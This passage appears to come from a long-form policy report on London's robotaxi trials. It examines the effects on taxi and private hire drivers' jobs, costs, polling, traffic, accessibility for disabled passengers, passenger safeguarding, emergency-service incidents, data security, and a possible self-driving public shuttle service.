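O'Beirne goes further and says he can't see where autonomous taxis could operate at all. His story doesn't support that, because many passengers need no help and may prefer to ride alone. It is a better argument for protecting black cabs, because fares from those passengers help to keep cabs on the road. If robotaxis took those fares, more cabbies might leave the trade, and a blind passenger could wait longer for a driver like O'Beirne.

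### Will they stay a novelty?

Phil Farrelly, the cabbie caught in the standoff near Tower Bridge, told the New York Times that robotaxis would probably work in some bigger American cities but would be "a novelty" in London. That is a fair description of Wayve's fleet today, which has 12 to 15 cars in service.

It is less convincing as a forecast. Waymo has been in full service in San Francisco only since 2024 and already provides about one in four ride-hailing journeys there, according to an estimate in TaxiPoint. Londoners seem more doubtful. London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) reports that 29% of respondents to the Transport Committee's YouGov survey said they were likely to use robotaxis, and only 17% expressed much trust in the companies. But 29% of the city's adults would be about two million people. Even if most of them never booked, the rest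 could support a fleet of several thousand cars.

Farrelly is not very worried about his job because he doubts that the technology will work. The fear that it will work is a separate objection and needs a different response. If the cars can't cope, the companies will lose money, most drivers will keep their work, and regulators will mainly have to stop the cars from getting in the way. If the cars work well, they will become more serious competitors with each software improvement. Better safety evidence would therefore address Farrelly's doubts but give private hire drivers more reason to worry.

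### Why private hire drivers have more to lose

Private hire drivers depend entirely on bookings and can't use taxi ranks, as the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026) explains. Taxi drivers would keep their street and rank work, because an app-based robotaxi service doesn't offer street hails or rank pickups, but they could lose the bookings they get through apps such as Freenow.

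Many private hire drivers already struggle to earn enough. In Hyphen's *Driverless cars could run us off the road* (2025), Kola Olalekan, who represents Uber drivers in the GMB union, said his earnings had been flat or falling every year since 2019. Drivers also report longer waits between bookings. London has about 11,000 more private hire drivers than in 2021/22, and TaxiPoint notes that more drivers will share the available work unless demand grows as quickly. Robotaxis did not cause these problems, but drivers now have less to fall back on if robotaxis take some of their work.

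Olalekan expects robotaxis to reduce drivers' incomes until those who can no longer cover their costs leave. That seems more likely than mass dismissals because, according to Ali Haydor, another GMB activist, 89% of drivers are self-employed. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers", who are entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay. But unlike employees, workers are not entitled to redundancy pay, so a driver who gradually lost bookings would probably receive no compensation.

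### What the unions told London's politicians

On 24 June, members of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) interrupted a Transport Committee hearing at which Waymo and Wayve were giving evidence. The committee had to pause several times before security officers removed the protesters, according to TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL*. The protesters asked why the committee had not invited drivers to take part. Rez Kamyabi, a driver for more than ten years, said the plans could push "tens of thousands of drivers into mass unemployment".

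Clive Efford MP had raised a similar complaint in the House of Commons on 23 April, when he said drivers feared they were being excluded from discussions about automation, according to TaxiPoint's *Driverless Uber rollout sparks MP concern over worker consultation*.

The London Assembly Transport Committee heard from representatives of the taxi and private hire trades during its inquiry. In the October report, Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, wrote that private hire drivers had said they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". The committee concluded that TfL should seek a fair transition for them, with funding.

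The unions want different things. The IWGB wants to stop the rollout, while the App Drivers & Couriers Union asked for a pause and warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, as the Morning Star reported. The GMB accepts that driverless services may come, but wants the DfT and TfL to start work on a "just transition" before deployment, including retraining and new jobs for drivers, according to GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*. The GMB also argues that disabled passengers rely on private hire drivers for help and reassurance. O'Beirne makes a similar point about cabbies.

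Alex Marshall, the IWGB's president, said that drivers in Texas and New York had "already halted the rollout". He is partly right about New York. The Irish Times reported that in February Governor Kathy Hochul scaled back plans for robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers objected. His claim about Texas is too sweeping, because by the end of June Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin with nobody at the wheel.

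### How many drivers could robotaxis replace?

Marshall also said that robotaxis threatened more than 100,000 drivers' jobs, roughly the whole private hire workforce. Replacing that many drivers would take a very large fleet.

Waymo's 3,000 American cars provide 500,000 rides a week, or about 167 each. If we assume that a London private hire driver completes 60 trips a week, one robotaxi could do the work of nearly three drivers. A fleet as large as Waymo's could do the work of about 8,300, or one in 13 of London's private hire drivers. Replacing all of London's private hire drivers would take about 40,000 cars, and Wayve has approval for 15.

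The estimate assumes that every robotaxi ride would otherwise have gone to a private hire driver. The real loss would be smaller if some passengers would have taken the bus or not travelled. But drivers could lose income well before robotaxis replaced a large share of them, especially if robotaxis took trips at the busiest hours and on the most profitable routes.

### What does removing the driver save?

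The companies don't appear to have published their costs per mile in London, but a rough calculation shows why they want to operate without drivers. If a car covers ten miles in an hour of work, a driver paid the 2026 minimum wage of £12.71 an hour costs £1.27 a mile.

The self-driving equipment is much cheaper if the company can spread its cost over enough miles. Converting a Jaguar starts at about $30,000 (£22,000), which is 13p a mile if the car drives 35,000 miles a year for five years. Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars in America, which would add about 5p a mile if each assistant cost £20 an hour.

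| Cost per mile | Ordinary private hire car | Supervised robotaxi | Driverless robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's time | £1.27 | £1.27 | None |
| Self-driving equipment | None | 13p | 13p |
| Remote assistance | None | None | 5p |
| Total of these costs | £1.27 | £1.40 | 18p |

On these figures, a supervised robotaxi costs more than an ordinary car and a driverless one costs far less. The figures leave out the car, electricity, insurance, repairs, cleaning, parking and software development. Some of these would reduce the saving. An Uber driver usually provides and cleans the car, but a robotaxi company has to pay for both.

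Lower costs don't necessarily lead to lower fares, and Waymo has said it can often charge a premium. If a driverless service charges the same fare as a human-driven one, the company keeps whatever it saves. Fares are more likely to fall if several companies compete, which would help passengers but make it harder for human drivers to earn a living.

### What happened to drivers in other cities?

The San Francisco figure shows how quickly Waymo can win passengers, but not how much work human drivers have lost. They would have lost a quarter of their trips if all of Waymo's passengers there would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft, and none if Waymo's arrival had increased the total number of trips by a third. The actual loss is probably between the two.

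Drivers could also earn less for the same number of trips if Uber and Lyft cut fares to compete. It is unclear how much drivers' earnings have changed in San Francisco or in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars have driven the most miles, or in Wuhan, where Baidu had over 500 robotaxis in June 2025, according to AFP. Taxi licensing records and drivers' earnings from before and after the robotaxis arrived would be much more useful to London than fleet sizes.

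In December 2025, the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, similarly said there was "no real evidence" yet of how driverless services would affect taxi use in the city, but accepted that they could take trips from taxis and private hire vehicles (TaxiPoint, *Mayor of London pledges to work with taxi trade*, 2025).

### Where do the 38,000 jobs come from?

The government forecast that self-driving vehicles could add 38,000 jobs and £42 billion to the economy by 2035. AFP's June 2025 report misstated the year as 2025.

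The government was already using the same numbers before the pilots, in its August 2022 policy paper *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025*, which the London Assembly cites in its call for evidence. They described the whole British self-driving industry in 2035, including private cars, rather than what robotaxis would do for London. They were based on the assumption that about 40% of new cars would be able to drive themselves by then.

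The £42 billion was also the expected size of a market, not the expected increase in British output. If someone in Britain buys an imported self-driving car for £40,000, the market grows by £40,000 but British output grows by much less.

The figure of 38,000 is the number of jobs created, before subtracting any that drivers lose. England had 417,300 taxi and private hire driver licences in April 2026, so the gain would disappear if one in 11 drivers lost their jobs (the share is slightly higher in practice, because some drivers hold two licences). The new jobs may also be outside London and need different skills, as a software job in Cambridge would.

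Other forecasts differ widely. The London Assembly's call for evidence cites both a motor industry estimate of £66 billion by 2040 and a newspaper headline about a million job losses. The government's figure reasonably illustrates what a successful British industry might be worth, but it is very little help in judging whether London's drivers would be better or worse off.

### "We're not here to replace anyone"

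Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher told Chan that the company was "not here to replace anyone" and wanted to add another option for people who would still take black cabs when it suited them. TaxiPoint reported that Freenow, which is testing Baidu's cars but also depends on black cab drivers, has said robotaxis won't replace the licensed taxi trade.

When a passenger chooses Waymo for a journey they would have made by cab, a cab driver loses a fare, even if Teicher is right that Waymo has no plan to push cabbies out. Uber's position is more awkward because it offers work to human drivers in London while preparing to offer their passengers driverless cars.

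According to TaxiPoint, developers also argue that the change will be gradual and will create new technical and operational jobs. A March headline in Fortune's *Taxi* quotes Waymo's boss as saying that the company will still need technicians and operators. Waymo will need them, but probably far fewer than the number of drivers it could replace. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes just over 300 full-time staff, and some of Waymo's assistants are based in the Philippines. Depots also need cleaners, mechanics and people to charge the cars, though it is unclear how many.

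For now, the trials create some driving work, because every car has a safety driver. Those jobs will disappear if the trials succeed.

### What would a fair transition involve?

TaxiPoint reported that one private hire union complained that the government was making laws to allow robotaxis without any matching plan to retrain drivers or protect their incomes. In his December answer, Khan said that innovation "must not be at the expense of jobs and livelihoods". He has since said that his AI and Jobs Taskforce, which Martha Lane Fox chairs, is considering the effect on private hire drivers, according to TaxiPoint.

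Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the London Assembly, wants every level of government to be more cautious, and said politicians should be willing to refuse robotaxis that don't meet Londoners' needs. The committee has long supported a cap on private hire vehicles, which the London Assembly argued would improve drivers' working conditions. A cap could protect existing drivers from new human competitors, but would do little for them if robotaxis were exempt.

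Retraining would have to suit two different groups. Many cabbies are close to retirement and might prefer help with the cost of leaving the trade, such as a payment for an expensive cab that has lost its value. Younger private hire drivers may need an income while they learn another job, since self-employed people earn nothing while they train.

It is unclear who would pay. A levy on robotaxi rides is one possibility, but it would raise little at first. If London's robotaxis gave as many rides as Waymo now gives across America, a 10p levy on each would raise £2.6 million a year, or about £23 for each private hire driver. The GMB wants the transition to begin before the cars are widely available, when a levy would raise almost nothing, so the government or TfL would probably have to provide the first money.

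## What could other Londoners gain or lose?

More Londoners oppose robotaxis than support them. The cars could help people whom the transport system serves badly, including many blind people and residents of the outer suburbs, but the models on trial can't carry passengers who stay in their wheelchairs. Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which could slow buses. Their effect on traffic depends mostly on what kind of journey they replace.

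### What Londoners told YouGov

YouGov surveyed 1,053 London adults online for the Greater London Authority (GLA) from 12 to 19 June 2026, about 11 weeks before the first paid rides. The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) gives the full results.

The main question was whether people supported or opposed, "in principle", the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London. These were described as self-driving cars operating for a ridesharing company, also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis. Two more questions covered how likely people were to use one and how far they would trust the companies to collect and analyse their personal data.

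| Percentage of respondents | Very positive | Fairly positive | Neither | Fairly negative | Very negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for robotaxis in London | 7 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| Likelihood of using one | 7 | 22 | Not an option | 22 | 39 | 11 |
| Trust with personal data | 2 | 15 | Not an option | 34 | 39 | 10 |

In total, 42% of people YouGov asked were opposed to robotaxis and 29% were in favour. Each figure could be about three percentage points out, so the gap is too big to be chance. More than three times as many people were strongly against robotaxis as strongly for them. But nearly three in ten had no view, and hardly anyone in London had ridden in a robotaxi at the time.

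Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, inner Londoners and private renters were more likely to support robotaxis and to say they would use them. Support was also higher among people in social grades ABC1, which roughly means households with professional, managerial or clerical jobs. The GLA did not publish percentages for these groups, so the size of the differences is unclear.

YouGov also asked people to choose up to three concerns. The most common were how the car would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), the risk of collisions (41%) and technical failure (39%). The absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology each concerned 28%, and job losses concerned 25%. Fewer people chose hacking (13%), cost (12%), privacy (7%) or congestion (6%). White and disabled Londoners were more likely than others to worry about unexpected situations, and women were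 more likely than men to worry about collisions.

Only 6% of Londoners chose congestion as a worry, which is striking because transport specialists talk about it so much. But respondents could pick only three worries, so some of the other 94% may also be concerned about traffic.

Caroline Russell, who chairs the Transport Committee, called the strength of opposition "concerning" and said the DfT and TfL should take the results seriously, according to the London Assembly. Highways News' *One in three Britons see no benefit to autonomous cars* reported a national poll in which 71% of people said they would prefer a taxi with a human driver and 8% a driverless one. Some of the 71% may choose differently if the driverless car is cheaper or arrives sooner.

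### Would robotaxis add to traffic?

The Mayor wants people to make 80% of trips on foot, by bicycle or on public transport, and a robotaxi ride does not count towards that target, however clean or safe it is. Extra driving would also make it harder to meet his target of cutting traffic by 10% to 15%.

One problem is the distance robotaxis drive without passengers, which the industry calls deadheading. They have to drive empty to pick up each passenger and to get to a charger. Ordinary minicabs run empty too, but their drivers have a reason to park between jobs. A company with no driver to pay may find it cheaper to keep an empty car moving than to park it in central London.

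Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of the miles they drive in California. For Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers, the state's air quality regulator put the share at about 39% in 2018. At those rates, a four-mile ride involves about eight miles of driving in a robotaxi and 6.6 in an ordinary Uber.

| How the passenger would otherwise have travelled | Driving avoided | Driving by the robotaxi | Change in traffic |
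|---|---|---|---|
| Private hire car | 6.6 miles | 8 miles | 1.4 miles more |
| Their own car | 4 miles | 8 miles | 4 miles more |
| Bus, Tube, bicycle or on foot | None | 8 miles | 8 miles more |

If London's robotaxis drove the same share of their miles empty as California's do, they would therefore add traffic whichever of these journeys they replaced. They would add the most when they took passengers from public transport, because the buses would still run without them.

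Wayve's 15 cars are too few to noticeably affect London's traffic. A fleet the size of Waymo's in America would drive about 210 million miles a year, or roughly 1% of the 20 billion that vehicles cover in London. The 40,000 or so cars needed to replace every private hire driver would drive 2.8 billion miles a year, which is 14% of London's traffic and about as much as the Mayor hopes to remove. Much of that driving would replace existing minicab journeys, so traffic would not rise by the full 14%.

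Citywide averages also understate the problem on particular roads. Ableman, the former TfL strategy director, told the Transport Committee on 9 June that he expects operators to concentrate on the busiest places, where they can make the most money (Jaffer, 2026, *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis*). The extra cars would delay buses, and slower buses would persuade more people to drive, which he called "a vicious circle". A driverless fleet, unlike a minicab fleet, is not limited by the number of drivers.

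### When could they reduce traffic?

Robotaxis could cut traffic if they drove fewer empty miles than the minicabs they replaced. If 30% of a robotaxi's miles were empty, a four-mile ride would take 5.7 miles of driving, almost a mile less than an Uber at the California rate. Waymo and Freenow told the committee on 24 June that their businesses depend on keeping cars busy and empty miles low, according to a summary by Open Council Network. That is true, but companies also want short waiting times, and the easiest way to provide them is to keep spare cars nearby.

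Sharing rides would help more. Suppose two neighbours who would each have driven four miles take the same robotaxi instead. Even if half its miles are empty, the robotaxi drives eight miles in total, the same as their two cars would have. If 30% are empty, it saves more than two miles. But the three companies' London plans are for individual bookings, and many people dislike sharing a small car with a stranger.

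Short robotaxi trips to a station might reduce traffic the most. A two-mile ride that lets somebody take the train instead of driving ten miles would replace ten miles of traffic with four. A household that could rely on robotaxis might also sell its car, then walk or take the bus for some of its other trips. This effect is plausible but very hard to predict.

Danny O'Gorman of Freenow told the committee about a "hybrid" service in which robotaxis fill gaps when demand is highest. Passengers would wait less for a car. But demand for cars often peaks when the roads are already full, which is when an extra car delays the most bus passengers.

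Public figures may not show which of these things is happening. In its *Government response*, the Department for Transport says it expects permit holders to publish the number of vehicles, miles driven and passenger journeys. These figures would not show the share of empty miles unless the companies also published how far each passenger travelled. The DVSA could fill this gap by publishing the data it will collect on empty running.

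### Wheelchair users and the trial cars

Every black cab has a ramp and enough room for a passenger to stay in a wheelchair, but the cars on trial have neither. The London Assembly Transport Committee pointed out that operators also plan to run the cars without a driver to help older or disabled people get in.

Wheelchair users who can move to an ordinary car seat could use a Wayve car now if the safety driver folded the chair and put it in the boot. Without a driver, they would need to bring somebody to do this, so the same car would become less accessible to them.

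An automatic ramp would solve only part of the problem. At the June hearing, Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers and a representative of the campaign group Transport for All said the cars would also need suitable handholds and fixing points for wheelchairs and other mobility aids. A wheelchair that isn't fixed in place can roll when the car brakes. Both speakers wanted disabled people to help design and test the service, and said TfL had so far had little contact with disability groups about it.

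Highways News' *Britons 'cautious but curious' about driverless taxis* reported a national survey in which 70.2% of adults said robotaxis must be fully accessible, with features such as wheelchair ramps and audio or visual guidance. Another 11.5% thought accessibility was unimportant.

Wheelchair users who never book a robotaxi could also lose out if competition takes more black cabs off the road. TaxiPoint reported that Hina Bokhari, a Liberal Democrat member of the London Assembly, cited claims that some operators abroad carry wheelchair users free and warned of a "massive threat" to black cabs. Free rides would help passengers who could use them, but they would be a poor replacement for black cabs if the service was limited to a few cars or a small area.

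Some campaigners object to the priority given to robotaxis. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, Giles (2026) reported that disabled people had raised concerns about safety and access, and saw the technology as a diversion from making public transport accessible. Only about a third of Tube stations have step-free access. But private companies are paying for the robotaxis, so stopping the trials would not by itself pay for any lifts.

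### What blind passengers could gain and lose

Driverless cars could let blind people travel alone by car for the first time. The trade body techUK argues that self-driving cars would give reliable door-to-door travel to older and disabled people who can't drive, and make it easier for them to reach work, healthcare and education. There would also be no driver to refuse a guide dog. Drivers sometimes do this, although the law forbids it unless they have a medical exemption.

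The start and end of a robotaxi trip are the hard parts for a blind passenger. The passenger first has to find the right car, which may have stopped across the road or some way past the door. Waymo's app can give walking directions and make the car play a sound, but these help less on a noisy street with several robotaxis waiting. When the trip ends, nobody can walk the passenger to an entrance, as the cabbie Frank O'Beirne did in Leicester Square.

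The balance will differ by person and by trip. Someone may value privacy and a predictable ride more than help on their daily trip to work, but might much prefer a human driver on a first visit to a hospital. Blind Londoners would gain most from having both services, and the Mayor has taken this position. His written answer, reported in TaxiPoint's *TfL insists autonomous vehicle rules must protect blind and partially sighted passengers*, says TfL wants the rules to protect "current accessible modes" and new services to work for blind and partially sighted people.

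### The DfT's accessibility panel

The roads minister, Simon Lightwood, told Parliament in April that self-driving services could increase disabled and older people's independence, and announced a panel to advise on accessibility. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles lists ten members, including researchers, designers, an NHS mobility specialist and people who already advise the government on disabled passengers. Posner is on the panel, which expects to meet every six to eight weeks.

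The panel will first help write guidance for the pilots and for the accessibility reports that permit holders must publish. It has no formal role in granting permits, and its advice does not bind the DVSA. Members must not share its papers outside their own organisations. If the panel warned that a proposed service would exclude wheelchair users, the DVSA could still approve the service, and the public might never learn of the warning.

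The reports could be more useful than the panel if they contain the right figures. Respondents to the government's consultation suggested publishing how often disabled passengers travel, how long they wait and how often an automatic ramp fails. With figures like these, a passenger could compare a robotaxi company's performance with its promises. Respondents also asked for telephone booking and a way to tell the car to wait longer at a stop.

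### What happens if a passenger is in danger?

A human driver can notice that a passenger is ill or frightened. Respondents to the consultation worried about several risks in cars without a driver, including sexual assault, human trafficking, children travelling alone, strangers getting into an occupied car, and "county lines", in which drug gangs use children as couriers. A professional body said that taxi and private hire drivers often help to identify and stop exploitation, and a local authority said that many councils train them to do it.

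The usual proposals are cameras, live tracking, a panic button and a link to a person in a control room. Waymo's cars already let passengers call support staff or end a ride early. The Department for Transport says some other potential operators are considering optional assistants who would travel in the car. Assistants would provide real help, but they would also bring back much of the wage cost that robotaxis are meant to avoid.

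These measures suit some emergencies better than others. A panic button helps a passenger who feels unwell but can still press it. A passenger who has had a severe stroke may be unable to, so somebody else has to notice. Software could raise an alarm when a passenger doesn't move, but most passengers who sit still are asleep or looking at their phones. A button is also little help to a teenager sitting beside an adult who is forcing them to make the trip.

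Live video could help staff catch more of these cases. One emergency services respondent wanted control rooms to watch the cars, especially those carrying children or people who are drunk or disabled. Waymo has far fewer remote assistants than cars, so it would need many more staff to watch every ride continuously. Software would probably have to choose which video to show staff, and passengers would lose some privacy.

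Drivers sometimes attack passengers, and a robotaxi removes that risk. Some women may feel safer alone in a car than with a man they don't know. But if a robotaxi always stops for people, they can trap its passenger by standing in front of it. In San Francisco in 2024, two men blocked a Waymo car this way and asked the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver could have reversed or told them to move.

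Remote staff will face lighter criminal record checks than safety drivers. The DfT thinks a basic check is reasonable at first for staff who never meet passengers, and compares them with people who take minicab bookings. The comparison is weak because a remote worker may be the only adult talking to a frightened child in a locked car, although companies would normally record the conversation.

The London Assembly Transport Committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers from assault or coercion, or for helping them in a medical emergency. According to the London Assembly, the committee still had so many questions about safeguarding in August that it did not expect TfL to consent to driverless rides at that stage. The companies could answer some of these questions by publishing how quickly their staff respond to a panic button in the cities where they already operate.

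### When robotaxis get in the way of emergency crews

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work. Cars stopped in front of fire engines or drove towards hoses. That month a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine that was on its way to a call, and the state regulator had Cruise halve its fleet during its investigation.

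Many robotaxis can also stop at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The software could treat a failed signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly, and the waiting cars added to the jams. In Wuhan on 31 March 2026, a system failure stopped about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis, leaving some passengers stuck in traffic.

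After the power cut, Waymo paused its service and then changed its software to use information about outages, so that its cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests for help. California has dealt with the problem through a law that, since July 2026, has let emergency services tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Robotaxis there must also let emergency crews speak to the company's staff.

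A stopped robotaxi could cause more trouble in London. On a street with only 3.5 metres between the parked cars, it would block a fire engine. In at least one London incident already, a Waymo car veered into an active crime scene in Harlesden, according to Jaffer. It is unclear whether the software or the safety driver was in control.

British emergency services asked the government for practical information, such as how to isolate a car's electrical system and where to cut the car open to free somebody. The April change to the permit regulations lets one service pass this information on to another. Officers may also need instructions for using their legal power to stop a self-driving vehicle. The DfT hopes companies will share the information and help with training voluntarily, and will consider making rules if they don't.

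Relying on goodwill is reasonable while every car has a safety driver who can move it, but it would be a poor arrangement for a driverless fleet. The Transport Committee heard evidence of disjointed contact between robotaxi companies and emergency crews, and wants TfL to require clear plans before consenting. A deadline like California's would be easy to write into those plans and to test before any passengers travelled.

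### Cameras and Chinese-made systems

Robotaxis record people who have never agreed to ride in one. The pictures can include pedestrians' faces, number plates and the fronts of homes. Cameras inside the car also record passengers, who may say private things on the way to a doctor or lawyer.

Operators assured the committee in June that they would obey data protection law, anonymise data where possible and delete it within a short time, though it is unclear how short. Companies need some recordings for months to investigate crashes and train their software, and faces are hard to remove without losing useful information, such as where a pedestrian was looking. The assurances seem not to have reached many people, since 73% in the YouGov survey had little or no trust in the companies with their data.

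Some critics also see Baidu's cars as a security risk. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so they fear that Baidu might have to hand over recordings. On 9 June, experts told the committee they were concerned about Chinese-made vehicles collecting data on London's streets, GB News reported. In the Highways News report, 41% of people agreed that only companies from Britain or allied countries should run driverless vehicles on British roads, while 24% disagreed and 35% didn't know.

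A foreign state would probably gain more from repeated recordings of particular people or sensitive buildings than from pictures of ordinary streets, most of which anyone can already see online. Someone who controlled software updates might also be able to stop a whole fleet remotely. The UN rules on cyber security and software updates, which form part of vehicle approval, deal better with attacks by outsiders than with pressure on the manufacturer.

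Baidu's partner Freenow was on the panel in June when operators gave assurances about privacy. Those assurances cover what data companies keep and for how long, but not which engineers can see it or in which country. It is unclear how Baidu itself answers the security concern. It could offer to store its London data in Britain, let an independent auditor check who has access, and give Freenow the power to reject software updates.

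Secrecy about safety data is also a problem. Jack Stilgoe of University College London told the committee that companies should not "mark their own homework" and should have to share information about near misses. Nick Reed, who advises the DfT on science, said the companies know far more about the technology than regulators do. A company can protect passengers' privacy and still publish where its cars braked sharply.

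### Could London run self-driving public transport?

Ableman's model for London is Oslo, where trials of self-driving vehicles began in 2019. The vehicles carry the livery of Ruter, the city's public transport authority. They take people from poorly connected areas to rail and bus hubs, so they add passengers to the existing network.

A similar service would suit London's outer boroughs best. Keith Prince, the Assembly member for Havering and Redbridge, suggested trials there because residents often struggle to travel between suburbs. Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign prefers shared shuttles in outer London to more private cars. But companies may not go there first, because inner Londoners, who already have the best public transport, were more likely to tell YouGov they would use a robotaxi.

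Drivers' wages are one reason quiet suburbs lack good buses. If a driver earning £12.71 an hour carries four passengers an hour, the wage alone costs about £3.18 per passenger. Removing the driver could make such a route affordable, and a larger vehicle with an automatic ramp could also serve people who can't use a Mach-E or a Jaguar. According to Open Council Network, Reed said Oslo's approach could help outer boroughs that would otherwise struggle to meet the 80% target.

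Oslo can't yet prove the savings are real, because no European city had a driverless service of this kind in October 2026. The vehicles are also expensive, and TfL would have to pay for journeys that are unprofitable for private companies. Some residents would keep driving because a shuttle that stops for several people is slower than a private ride.

A public self-driving shuttle service would give TfL continuing control that it lacks over a commercial robotaxi service. TfL already sets the routes and fares of London's buses and pays private firms to run them. With a similar contract, it could decide where the shuttle goes and how many vehicles it uses, and could withhold payment if they blocked junctions. The shuttle would still need a national permit.

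Ableman believes London has time to plan because the technology is still too expensive for companies to put large numbers of cars on the streets. London may have less time than he thinks. Wayve's sensors are already cheap by its own estimate, and fleets could grow quickly once regulators allow them to run without drivers.

People in other cities also seem keener on better public transport than on robotaxis. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reports that 83% of adults surveyed in nine European capitals supported more and better trams, metros and trains, with better links to the suburbs, while opinion on self-driving vehicles was divided. Clean Cities campaigns for greener transport, but the result fits the doubts that Londoners expressed to YouGov.

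Wright reported that the Transport Committee argued in October that London should start from "the transport problems it is trying to solve" and then ask how the technology could help. On 3 December the London Assembly requested research into public transport. That research should compare self-driving shuttles with additional ordinary buses, which TfL could run without waiting for a permit.
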